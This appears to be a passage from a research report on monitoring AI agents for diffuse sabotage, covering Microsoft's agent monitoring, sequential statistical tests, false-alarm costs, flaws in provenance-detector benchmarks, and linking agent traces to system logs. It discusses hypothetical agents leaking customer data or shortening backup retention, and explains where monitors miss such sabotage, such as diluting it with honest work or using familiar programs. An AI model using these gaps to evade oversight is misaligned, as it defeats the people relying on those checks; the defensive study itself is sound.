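Microsoft already sells baseline monitoring for agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), by a security specialist outside the company, describes the settings and logs. Each managed agent gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's account management system, with named owners, sign-in records and a risk score.

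According to Microsoft's documentation, Entra learns what each agent normally does and flags departures from it, such as access to a resource the agent doesn't usually use or a sudden increase in sign-ins. Microsoft also lists three other signals: failed attempts to reach resources, sign-ins on behalf of a user whose own account looks risky, and an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised. Entra uses these signals to rate the agent's risk as low, medium or high, and can block high-risk agents automatically. The detections are all offline, so they may come too late to stop the activity that triggered them.

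Defender, Microsoft's security monitoring product, records more detail. Scalzi explains that Defender can inspect each tool call before it runs and block suspicious ones for agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents. It can also save excerpts from prompts. For coding agents on employees' computers, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, Defender collects data through interfaces that the agent's developer provides. Part of that record comes from the agent's own software, so it is less independent than a kernel log. If an agent has no such interface, Defender can inspect its network requests instead. In November 2026, monitoring of local agents was available only in a test version.

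In the leak case, Entra would probably find nothing unusual compared with the agent's baseline, because the agent often reads customer data and sends archives. Changing the retention period in the backup case might count as unfamiliar access, but only if Entra treats the backup settings as a separate resource from the servers the agent maintains. None of the five signals compares an agent with its peers. Microsoft describes several of them as possible signs that an attacker is using an agent's credentials, and they are better suited to detecting that than to detecting an agent that misuses its own credentials.

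## How weak evidence adds up and what false alarms cost

Risk scores for agents usually combine many weak signals, and an operator has to decide what score should trigger an investigation. A threshold that is too low will flag honest agents every day, while one that is too high may let a saboteur finish before anyone investigates. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1940s, and their results give a rough idea of how many suspicious steps it takes to detect sabotage. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how the quantities depend on one another.

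### The weight of one action

NoDoze and Kairos measure how unlikely an event is in normal work. An event that is rare in honest work may be just as rare in sabotage, however, and then it is no evidence of either. The log-likelihood ratio compares the two possibilities:

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of observing x if the agent is honest, and f₁(x) is the probability if it is carrying out sabotage. A positive log-likelihood ratio favors sabotage, and a negative one favors honesty. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

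Suppose a monitoring rule fires on 30% of honest actions and 45% of the actions in a sabotage campaign. When the rule fires, the log-likelihood ratio for sabotage is ln(0.45 / 0.30), or 0.405 nats. When it doesn't fire, the ratio is ln(0.55 / 0.70), or −0.241 nats. The average per action is 0.45 × 0.405 − 0.55 × 0.241, or about 0.05 nats, during sabotage and about −0.047 nats during honest work. If the actions are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add up, so a rule that is nearly useless for judging one action can provide convincing evidence over hundreds.

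### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test based on this running total. The total starts at zero, and the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation is added to it. Testing stops with a finding of sabotage if the total reaches an upper threshold, or of honesty if it falls to a lower one.

An upper threshold of ln(1/α) on the log-likelihood ratio keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest agent at or below α. This is because the likelihood ratio averages 1 during honest work, however long the monitoring lasts, and a quantity that averages 1 and cannot be negative can reach a million in at most one case in a million. For a false-alarm chance of at most one in a million, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A campaign that adds 0.05 nats per action would reach it after about 276 actions.

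If the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used the test to detect scanners, outsiders who try one address after another on a network in search of a server to attack. Scanners behave very differently from legitimate visitors. The researchers assumed that 80% of a legitimate visitor's connections succeed but only 20% of a scanner's, so each failed connection adds ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 nats. They aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate and 99% detection, which sets the threshold at 4.6 nats, so four failures in a row are enough to pass it. At one laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the existing software had flagged, after an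 average of four attempts each, while the existing software needed 20.

Jung and colleagues also calculated how the test slows down as scanners and legitimate hosts behave more alike. If 40% of a scanner's connections succeeded, the average number of attempts needed to detect it would rise from 5.4 to 11.8. Diffuse sabotage resembles honest work far more closely than such a scanner resembles a legitimate host.

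*E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) applies a similar test to AI agents. A second model scores the agent's work after each step, and the test compares the sequence of scores with those from past successes and failures. It controls the false-alarm rate at every step, so an operator can check continually without accumulating extra false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a looser threshold than 1/α can detect more, but with a weaker guarantee. E-valuator predicts whether the agent's final answer will be wrong, and there are plenty of past examples to support that prediction. Adapting it to detect sabotage would require examples of sabotage, which hardly anyone has.

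### Agents that change

Wald's test suits an agent that is either honest or hostile throughout, but it is less well suited to one that turns to sabotage after months of honest work. In the example above, 1,000 honest actions would bring the total down to about −47 nats. If the test had no lower threshold, it would then take about 1,220 hostile actions to trigger an alarm, because the first 940 or so would only bring the total back to zero. With a lower threshold, the test would have ended long before the sabotage began, with the agent judged honest and no further monitoring.

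The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W_n = max(W_(n−1) + ℓ(x_n), 0)

If the rule fires once, stays silent twice and then fires twice, W goes from 0.405 to 0.164, then to 0 instead of −0.077, then to 0.405 and 0.811. Honest work keeps W close to zero, so W reaches 13.8 nats roughly 276 actions after a campaign begins, whenever it begins.

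*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. In the simulation, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm long before the change.

The guarantee is weaker than in Wald's test. With a threshold of 13.8 nats, an honest agent will take at least a million actions on average before causing a false alarm, but it will cause one eventually. A company whose agents take a million actions a day could expect up to one false alarm a day.

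Some detectors also give old evidence less weight over time, as UNICORN does with patterns unconnected to recent activity. This limits how much evidence can build up against a slow campaign. If the total shrank by 1% with every action and each action added an average of 0.05 nats, the total would level off at around 5 nats and seldom get near 13.8.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations treat each action as a fresh piece of evidence, but real actions come in groups. Suppose the rule fires on anything the agent does in a certain folder, and an honest job requires 35 actions there. The total rises by 35 × 0.405, or 14.2 nats, which triggers an alarm, although the 35 actions show only that the agent had a job in that folder. A detector could count the whole job as one observation, but it would collect evidence much more slowly. Jung and colleagues note that dependence between observations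 can also keep the total from reaching either threshold, because evidence for and against can alternate.

The test also requires knowing how honest agents behave. In the example, the total stays level on average if the rule fires on about 37% of actions. If new assignments raise the rate for honest work from 30% to 40%, the total will drift upward and every honest agent will eventually trigger an alarm. Jung and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Of the 33 harmless visitors that their test flagged at one site, 29 were web crawlers and proxies, which normally make many failed connections. More data would not have cleared them, because they behaved more like scanners than like the harmless visitors in the model.

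A wrong model of sabotage does less damage than a wrong model of honest work. The limit on false alarms depends only on the model of honest work, so it holds even if the designers misjudge what saboteurs do. But the test may then fail to detect them. If the rule fires on 35% of a saboteur's actions instead of the 45% the designers expected, the total tends to fall and the saboteur looks honest.

Xie and colleagues list dependence and changing behavior among the main challenges for modern uses of these methods. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Wald's test keeps some of its efficiency with dependent data under certain conditions, but designers still have to know how the data are dependent. They will rarely know this well for an agent whose model and tasks change every few weeks.

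### Sabotage diluted by honest work

All 276 actions in the first example belonged to the campaign. A real saboteur would also do a great deal of ordinary work, and the detector would not know which actions to count. If a small fraction e of the actions are sabotage, the average evidence per action is approximately

D ≈ e² × χ² / 2

where χ² is the chi-square distance between sabotage and honest work:

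χ² = Σ (f₁(x) − f₀(x))² / f₀(x)

Take a sharper rule than before, one that fires on 10% of honest actions and 40% of sabotage steps. Its chi-square distance is 0.3² / 0.1 + 0.3² / 0.9, which is exactly 1. If every action were sabotage, about 44 actions would provide 13.8 nats. Dilution changes this drastically:

| Share of sabotage (e) | Evidence per action (nats) | Actions needed | Sabotage steps among them |
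|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005 | 276,000 | 2,760 |
| 5% | 0.00125 | 11,000 | 550 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 690 | 138 |

The approximation is best for small e. At 20%, an exact calculation for this rule gives about 800 actions instead of 690.

The square in the formula comes from random variation. Over 276,000 honest actions, the rule would fire about 27,600 times, give or take 160. Sabotage in 1% of the actions adds about 830 firings, which is enough to stand out. Halving the share of sabotage would halve this excess, and the detector would need four times as many actions for the excess to stand out equally well. The weaker rule from the first example has a chi-square distance of only about 0.11 and would need about 2.6 million actions at a share of 1%.

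If provenance tracing can isolate a subset of the agent's actions in which 20% are sabotage instead of 1%, the detector needs only 1/400 as many actions and 1/20 as many sabotage steps. Errors in the baseline also matter less in such a subset. When 1% of actions are sabotage, the rule's firing rate rises from 10% to 10.3%, and almost any change in the agent's assignments could cause the same increase. When 20% are sabotage, the rate rises to 16%, which is harder to mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

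Dependency explosion reverses the gain. If false links make the subset ten times larger without adding any sabotage steps, the share of sabotage steps falls from 20% to 2% and the number of actions needed rises from 690 to about 69,000. In the backup case, tracing cannot isolate the three changes.

This report's two cases also contain far fewer than 138 harmful steps. To reach 13.8 nats in three steps, each step would have to be 100 times as likely in sabotage as in honest work. Shortening a retention period has a much lower ratio than that. Adding up weak evidence works best against an agent that repeats itself, such as one that leaks a few records every day for a year.

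### The cost of searching

The right subset to examine isn't known in advance, so the software has to try many, and any of them could have a high total by chance. With 10,000 subsets and a false-alarm chance of one in a million for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1%. To keep the overall chance at one in a million, the software has to raise its threshold by ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, to 23 nats. This raises the number of actions needed to reach the threshold from 690 to about 1,150.

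That is a small penalty for trying 10,000 subsets, but it depends on having a short list. Trying every possible set of 690 actions out of 276,000 would add a penalty of about 4,800 nats, far more evidence than the sabotage could supply. Tracing helps because it proposes a limited number of candidates without considering how suspicious their steps look. If an analyst picks out the most suspicious actions first, the analyst learns very little from finding that they look suspicious together.

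The shape of the graph also affects how much evidence detection requires. *Searching for a trail of evidence in a maze* (Arias-Castro, Candès and colleagues, 2008) studies networks in which every node has a random score and the scores along one unknown path may be slightly higher than the rest. In a tree where each node leads to two new ones, the number of possible paths doubles with every step, so each step adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the evidence required. Reliable detection is possible only if each node on the path supplies at least that much. A longer path does not help, because the evidence required grows as fast as the evidence supplied.

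In a lattice, where paths keep meeting and sharing nodes, much weaker signals are enough for detection. If all paths are equally likely, the necessary rise in the scores is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the path's length. A detector may then be able to show that an unusual path exists without being able to locate it, which would give an operator good reason to distrust an agent but no particular action to investigate.

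Provenance graphs fall somewhere in between, because a trace branches whenever an agent writes several files and the branches meet again when it reads them back. The model also assumes that scores are independent, whereas neighboring events in a real graph tend to look suspicious together. The results can therefore help identify which graphs are hard to search, but they cannot be used to set a threshold for a real system.

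### When sabotage is rare

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are true, but if it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Improving the detection rate makes little difference, so Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve.

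The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions, ten of which contain sabotage. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. Perfect recall would add one true alert. To make half the alerts true, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about nine in a million.

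In nats, the starting log odds are −11.5 for odds of one in 100,000, and an alert from this detector adds ln(0.9 / 0.001), or 6.8. The total is −4.7, which is the same 0.9%. If the evidence from a session reached Wald's threshold of 13.8 nats, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favor of sabotage.

This also shows how alert correlation could help. If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 8 of the 10 sabotage sessions would set off both detectors, and only one harmless session would. But if the same innocent event sets off both, as a large delivery to a contractor easily could, the second alert adds almost no evidence of sabotage.

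Axelsson's figures were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and nobody knows the base rate for sabotage by agents. It may be zero, in which case every alert is false. Sabotage is also unlikely to be spread evenly across models, because copies of a model may share a disposition to it. If a new model sabotaged 1% of its sessions, the detector in the example would raise about 10,000 alerts instead of 1,000, and the operator would notice the increase without investigating any of them. But ten sabotage sessions would add only 9 alerts, too few to stand out in a total that normally varies by about 30.

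### What analysts face

The best measurements of this burden come from ordinary security teams. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115 million network alerts from four years at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has a nine-person security team. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020.

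The researchers sorted 14.4 million of these alerts by cause. Only 1,114, about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks, and a single noisy break-in accounted for 1,101 of those. Failed attacks caused 27% of the alerts. At least 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled security test.

False alarms from agents are likely to be benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches harmless activity. A rule that flags large transfers of customer data is working properly when it flags an honest delivery, so fixing errors in the rule will not remove the alert. Interviews with 20 members of security teams in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also suggest that most so-called false positives are benign triggers.

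Even with all these alerts, the supercomputing center's network monitoring missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. In several of the quiet cases, an intruder used a valid account and took only a little data or sent a few emails. These attacks most resemble what an untrusted agent could do.

Each alert also takes time to judge. At 20 minutes each, roughly the figure behind NoDoze's estimated savings, the 1,000 false alerts in the agent example would occupy one analyst for more than eight weeks. The analyst would also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 members of a security team real alarms from their own workplace. The team members judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. An analyst with that accuracy on both true and false alerts would recognize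 7 or 8 of the 9 sabotage sessions and mistake about 170 honest ones for sabotage.

### What triage saves

Several companies use software to close alerts before an analyst sees them. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Broadcom that groups alerts by the command that started the program that triggered them. Of the 102 million alerts used for training, more than half fell into just 1,638 groups. When a new alert belongs to a familiar group and has no unusual features, the system treats it as harmless. It filtered out 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

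That is a large reduction, but one of Broadcom's customers received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day. Removing 82% of the lower figure would still leave nearly 7 million. NoDoze and RapSheet did well in small tests, but Oliver and colleagues rejected such methods because they can take tens of seconds or minutes per alert. They estimate that Kairos, one of the faster provenance systems, could handle about 8 alerts a second, while their own system handled more than 1,300.

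*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes another approach, in which software at the security company Sophos learns from analysts' past decisions about similar alerts, including very recent ones, and predicts what an analyst would do with each new alert. Over six months and about 3.1 million alerts, the software cut the number shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

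Turcotte and colleagues trained the software to predict whether an analyst would open an investigation, not whether an attack took place. If analysts regularly dismiss the steps of diffuse sabotage because each one is defensible, the software will learn to dismiss them too. Carbon Filter could also miss sabotage that an agent commits with its usual commands, because the agent would fall into a familiar group.

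### Does ranking solve the problem?

Axelsson assumes that all alarms are equal and that a person has to deal with each one. In practice, a team can rank its alerts and investigate only as many as it has time for, as Google's analysts did in the test of Facade. Language models can also review every alert at little cost. Suppose a model reviews the 1,009 alerts in the agent example and passes on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. An analyst would then have about 18 alerts to check, 8 of them true, which is a comfortable workload.

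*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes waiting-time policies, a different compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive, as it does in Wald's test. Waiting is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly and the company can reverse it, but it is a poor choice if the next step may delete the last good backup.

These replies weaken the base-rate argument. A false-positive rate of 0.1% can be acceptable if a second stage removes most of the errors with little effort, and Hugging Face's detection of the July intrusion began with software that sorted alerts in this way. But a ranking helps only if sabotage scores higher than most honest work. The second stage is also useful only if it can recognize the first stage's mistakes, and a model that reads the same log entry will often repeat them, flagging the same innocent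 transfer or passing the same leak as routine.

A reviewer can do better by consulting information the detector did not use. In the leak case, it could open the archive and check whether the contractor was supposed to receive customer records. In the backup case, it could try to restore a server. Either check could provide more evidence than hundreds of further log entries, and would take far less effort than having an analyst reconstruct a month of the agent's work.

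## What benchmark scores for provenance detectors measure

Published detection and false-alarm rates for provenance detectors come mostly from a few public recordings of staged attacks. Three research groups re-examined these rates in 2025 and 2026 and found that they can depend heavily on how researchers label the attacks, count the alarms and choose which trained model to report.

### The staged attacks

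DARPA's Transparent Computing program had a goal very close to detecting diffuse sabotage, although it targeted outside intruders. *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018) describes the goal as connecting activities that are "individually legitimate but collectively indicate malice".

The program held five exercises, and researchers mostly use data from the third (E3) and the fifth (E5). For E3, in April 2018, the plan was for each of five teams to run its own recording software on one computer. The datasets are named after the teams' projects: Cadets, ClearScope, FiveDirections, Theia and Trace. Scripts generated harmless activity on every machine and kept running while a dedicated team attacked. The attackers worked only on weekdays from about nine to five, so that the teams building detectors could watch live without needing too many staff.

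According to FKIE-CAD, a German research group that catalogs security datasets, E3 lasted eight days. Some attacks imitated a state stealing proprietary and personal information, and others imitated criminals seeking personal data. The team also launched a few one-off attacks with Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit. E5 lasted ten days in May 2019 and imitated known APT groups. FKIE-CAD says the attack methods grew more sophisticated as the exercise went on.

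These short recordings are used to test detectors of patient intruders. The engineers who built the test range had planned a long-term data store, which they believed a real deployment would need, but the exercises were too short and too small to require it (Griffith, Kong et al., 2020, *Scalable Transparency Architecture for Research Collaboration (STARC)*). Data from a week or so cannot show how well a detector connects steps that are months apart.

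Another DARPA dataset, Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC), contains attacks by a red team, specialists who play the part of intruders. The test framework in *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) uses data from three of OpTC's Windows computers, with one attack on each.

ATLASv2 is a newer dataset from university researchers, who staged a new version of the attacks from an earlier study called ATLAS. A commercial monitoring tool recorded two Windows computers in July 2022, during four days of normal use and two days of attacks. The researchers staged ten attack scenarios on one computer and six on the other, but many scenarios use similar malicious code.

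### How researchers label an attack

To score a detector, researchers need a list of the nodes it should have flagged. DARPA's attackers wrote a report of what they had done, but nobody marked the corresponding events in the logs. Researchers have to find those events themselves, and Keromytis warns that the traces described in the report are not always in the data.

*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes three shortcuts researchers use to label malicious activity. Some label every node within two steps of a known attack node as malicious. Some divide the log into batches and count a whole batch as malicious if it contains part of an attack. Others label everything that descends from a node the attacker controlled, including the normal work a hijacked program does afterward. When Bilot, Pasquier and their coauthors checked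 the logs by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each dataset, whereas earlier studies had labelled thousands.

Tracing can also produce labels. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) use the REAPr labels in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. REAPr's makers traced forward from the start of each attack and backward from its final effects, and labelled the processes that both traces reached. If only the forward trace reached a process, its role in the attack is not clear from DARPA's report, so Guerra and colleagues leave that process out of the scoring.

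In 2025, researchers rebuilt OpTC's labels from the red team's descriptions, the process IDs of the red team's software and the addresses of its control servers. Guerra and colleagues left OpTC out of their comparison because these labels mark events and network connections, while REAPr marks processes. They also left out E5 because they found no public audit of the errors and ambiguous nodes in its labels.

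### ThreaTrace's 994 alarms

Researchers can also count alarms differently. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, ran the released version of ThreaTrace on the E3 Cadets data, where it raised 994 alarms among 357,173 nodes. They then scored the same alarms four ways, pairing each of two lists of labels with each of two counting rules.

Under strict counting, an alarm is correct only if the flagged node is labelled malicious. ThreaTrace's own evaluation is looser: it counts a missed malicious node as found if the detector detects another node within two steps of it. It also excludes false alarms on harmless nodes within two steps of a node labelled malicious.

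| Labels | Strict precision | Precision with credit for nearby nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's list (12,852 nodes) | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus's list (46 nodes) | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

ThreaTrace flagged only 7 of the 12,847 nodes counted as found, so its reported precision of 0.938 comes almost entirely from nodes it did not flag. The rule also removed 144 of the 987 false alarms.

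About 3.6% of all nodes are on ThreaTrace's own list, so randomly chosen nodes would have been right five times as often as the detector's alarms. But on Orthrus's much shorter list, the alarms were right about 70 times as often as randomly chosen nodes would have been, although 985 of the 994 alarms were still false.

Changing only the label list can have an equally large effect. Another detector, Magic, has a precision of 0.944 on Cadets with ThreaTrace's labels, but only 8 of the same 13,575 alarms are correct with Orthrus's labels.

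Much of the graph is close to an attack, so closeness alone is a weak reason to give a detector credit for a false alarm, even though an analyst who investigates a neighbor of the attack may find the attack itself. Moon and colleagues found that 79% of the false alarms from another detector, Velox, on Cadets were within two steps of a labelled node, but so were 82% of similar harmless nodes that had raised no alarm. On Theia the figures were 85% and 71%, a real but modest difference.

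### A simple detector matches complex ones

A fairer comparison runs different detectors on the same data with the same labels. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight published systems and Velox, a simple detector it introduced. It compared them by attack detection precision (ADP), which measures how well a detector ranks at least one node from every attack above harmless nodes.

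ADP is calculated by working down the detector's ranking from the most suspicious node, recording at each point the precision so far and the share of attacks with at least one node found. ADP is the area under the curve that plots this share against precision. It is 1 if the detector finds every attack without a false alarm, and close to 0 if it finds them only among a great many harmless nodes.

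Suppose a computer was attacked twice, and each attack has a single malicious node. If the nodes rank first and fourth, the detector finds half the attacks at a precision of 1 and both at a precision of 0.5, so its ADP is about 0.88. If the second node ranks 100th instead, ADP falls to about 0.51, and if it ranks 10,000th, ADP is still about 0.50. Moon and colleagues found a real case of this. One trained copy of Orthrus had an ADP of 0.501 even though the last attack first appeared at rank 6,754.

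Velox turns the text attached to each node, such as a file path, a command line or a network address, into a list of numbers. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict the type of operation that connects two nodes, and Velox flags the nodes as suspicious if the prediction is poor. Kairos makes a similar prediction but also uses each node's history and neighbors. Velox uses neither, yet it matched or beat the other systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. On Cadets, only Velox and Orthrus had nearly perfect ADP, and Velox needed much less time and memory.

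Bilot and Pasquier had not expected text alone to reveal these attacks so well, and they ask whether the datasets are realistic. They cite earlier work that found the harmless activity too artificial and the attacks too conspicuous, both of which make detection easier. They also found that results could vary widely between training runs with identical settings.

Moon and colleagues later found an error in the released Velox code. If a node had outgoing edges and d incoming edges in the same batch of events, the code multiplied the numbers representing that node by 1 + 1/d. This gave the network information about how busy the node was, in addition to its text. Correcting the error lowered ADP on Cadets by an average of 0.38 but had no clear effect on Theia. With a different way of converting file paths into numbers, the corrected Velox still reached an ADP of 1.00 on Cadets. Simple detectors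 therefore remain competitive, but the original results do not show that text alone was enough.

### Choosing a model with the answers in hand

While training a neural network, researchers usually save a copy, called a checkpoint, after some of the passes through the data, and then choose which checkpoint to report. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for Orthrus and Velox selects the checkpoint that scores best on the test. The code for ThreaTrace and Magic also uses the test's attack labels, to accept a set of models or to set a threshold. A company could not use such labels, because it doesn't have a list of the attacks it is trying to find.

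To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies each of Orthrus and the corrected Velox on Cadets and on Theia. For each copy, they compared the checkpoint with the best test score to the last checkpoint, which can be chosen without any knowledge of the attacks.

| Detector and dataset | Mean ADP, chosen with test labels | Mean ADP, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, Cadets | 0.526 | 0.280 |
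| Velox, Cadets | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, Theia | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, Theia | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Without the test labels, mean ADP fell by 0.16 to 0.33. Orthrus still scored higher on Cadets, and Velox still scored higher on Theia. A study that uses test labels can therefore identify the better detector correctly but greatly overstate how well it works.

Most of the advantage came from picking the checkpoint at which each copy happened to do well on that test. To check whether the detectors work better with less training, Moon and colleagues chose each copy's checkpoint according to the test scores of the other 39 copies. The resulting averages differed from those of the last checkpoint by at most 0.04.

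The effect was smaller elsewhere. Across 30 combinations of detector, settings and dataset, the median decrease in ADP was 0.032, probably in part because ADP was already very low for many of them.

The workload behind these averages may matter more to a security team. With the last checkpoint of either Orthrus or Velox, an analyst working down the ranking for Cadets would need to examine about 1,200 nodes on average to reach every attack. For Orthrus, the number was only 15 on ClearScope but more than 15,000 on Theia. For Kairos, it was about 8,800 on Cadets, although this comparison puts Kairos at a disadvantage because it was designed to flag periods of time rather than individual nodes.

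### A threshold set by one score

A detector also needs a threshold for raising alarms. Velox uses the highest score in its validation data, a sample of harmless activity kept separate from the training data. This requires no attack labels, but the false-alarm rate then depends on the amount of validation data.

Suppose the validation data contain N nodes, and the detector then scores one new harmless node. If all N + 1 scores come from the same kind of activity, each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the new node exceeds all the others and raises a false alarm is therefore

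P(false alarm) = 1 / (N + 1)

With 100,000 validation nodes, a million harmless test nodes would produce about 10 false alarms on average. Halving the validation data would double that number.

The actual number of false alarms can vary a great deal, because a single validation score sets the threshold for all million nodes. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 1 in 11 chance of no false alarms and a 1 in 20 chance of more than 30. The calculation also requires that there are no ties and that the two sets of scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern.

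These conditions can easily fail. Velox gives a node the highest score of any edge connected to it, so a longer test period gives each node more chances to exceed the threshold. New kinds of work can also raise scores. In one ClearScope test, most false alarms were network connections that had not appeared in training.

When Moon and colleagues reduced the validation data but kept one trained detector and its test scores fixed, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. Alarm counts can vary just as much between training runs. Of 40 copies of the corrected Velox on Cadets, four raised more than 1,000 alarms each, while the others averaged fewer than four.

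An agent's scores would often not be exchangeable, because new models and assignments change its work. A single high-scoring act of sabotage in the validation data would also raise the threshold for everything the agent did afterwards.

### A list of familiar programs

Guerra and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using the same rules for every detector. They used REAPr labels, chose checkpoints and thresholds without using the test period, and averaged results over five training runs. They compared four detectors (Velox, Orthrus, Magic and their own new detector, Theseus) with an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in training.

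On four E3 datasets, the allowlist had a higher F1 than any of the learned detectors at their chosen thresholds:

| Dataset | Allowlist F1 | Best learned detector's F1 | Allowlist recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) | 1% |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) | 4% |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) | 82% |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) | 60% |

The allowlist also did best on both ATLASv2 computers, where Guerra and colleagues compared it only with Velox and Theseus.

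F1 is stricter than ADP because it depends on how many of the attack processes a detector finds, while ADP requires only one node from each attack. On Cadets, Velox had a precision of 0.883 and an ADP of 0.870 but found well under 1% of the attack processes. Those detections could be enough to start an investigation, but an analyst would still have to reconstruct almost the whole attack.

Theia is an exception among these datasets because one learned detector clearly did better than the others. Guerra and colleagues compared detectors by average precision, which is high only when a detector ranks most of the attack processes near the top. Theseus scored 0.551, and the next best detector, Magic, scored 0.088. Lowering Theseus's threshold by 40% also increased its F1 to 0.623, more than twice the allowlist's, with fewer false alarms. But the researchers found this threshold using the test results,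 so a company could not have known in advance to use it.

Theia may suit a learned detector because its logs contain more information. Guerra and colleagues estimate a log's information by multiplying the share of descriptive fields that are filled in by the variety of words in them, measured in bits. Theia scores 6.72 (0.870 × 7.72) and Cadets scores 1.74 (0.240 × 7.25). The researchers caution that the datasets also differ in their attacks and ordinary activity, so this comparison does not show that richer logs caused the improvement.

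### Applying the scores to agents

These re-evaluations show that some published scores are too high and that detectors can rely heavily on program names. None of them tested an AI agent, so any conclusion about agents is an inference from the kinds of attack in the data.

On Trace and Theia, most attack processes ran programs whose names or paths had not appeared in training. An untrusted agent could carry out the leak or the backup changes with programs it uses every day, and the allowlist would flag nothing. Guerra and colleagues note that attackers can evade it this way. A learned detector might still detect something unusual in how the agent used those programs, but a high score on attacks that ran unfamiliar programs is little evidence that it would.

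Cadets may be the most relevant dataset for agents, because the allowlist's recall of 1% suggests that nearly all of its attack processes had familiar names. The learned detectors also found very few of these processes. This result is discouraging, but it may partly reflect Cadets' unusually sparse logs, which contain only 130 distinct commands among nearly 225,000 processes.

When Guerra and colleagues looked for new commands instead of new program names on Trace, recall rose from 82% to 98%, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.03% to 28%. The false-positive rate could be even higher for agents.

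The scoring rules would also need to change. Any two files that an agent's runtime reads or writes are at most two steps apart in the graph. Rules that give credit for flagging nearby nodes could therefore count an alarm about Wednesday's price list in the leak case as finding the stolen customer data.

Labelling whole processes would cause the same problem. If researchers labelled the runtime as malicious because of one leak, an alarm about any of its legitimate work would count as correct. Guerra and colleagues recommend adding labels for individual events, which REAPr already provides for three of the four E3 datasets. Event labels would work for the leak case, where tracing from both ends identifies the steps. In the backup case, where tracing fails, whoever staged the test would have to label each change directly.

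LLNL, a US government laboratory, offers recordings of two-week exercises on networks of 10 to 22 Windows workstations. One set includes labelled living-off-the-land attacks, in which intruders use familiar software already on the machine. Testing detectors on these attacks would show how much the detectors depend on unfamiliar names, but not whether they can separate an agent's sabotage from its honest work.

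## Linking an agent's messages and tool calls to system events

In the backup case, a kernel log would record that one of the agent's processes wrote to a configuration file, but not that the agent was working on a request to cut storage costs. The agent trace would contain the request, the tool call and the agent's explanation, but it might omit side effects of the program the agent ran, such as changes to other files. An analyst needs both records and a reliable way to match them to judge whether an action served the agent's task.

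*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The system log looks the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a planted document led the agent to do it. With ordinary software, an analyst can usually find the reason for a system call in the program's code. An agent's action depends on how a model interpreted everything in its context, and the kernel does not record that interpretation.

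### What each record misses

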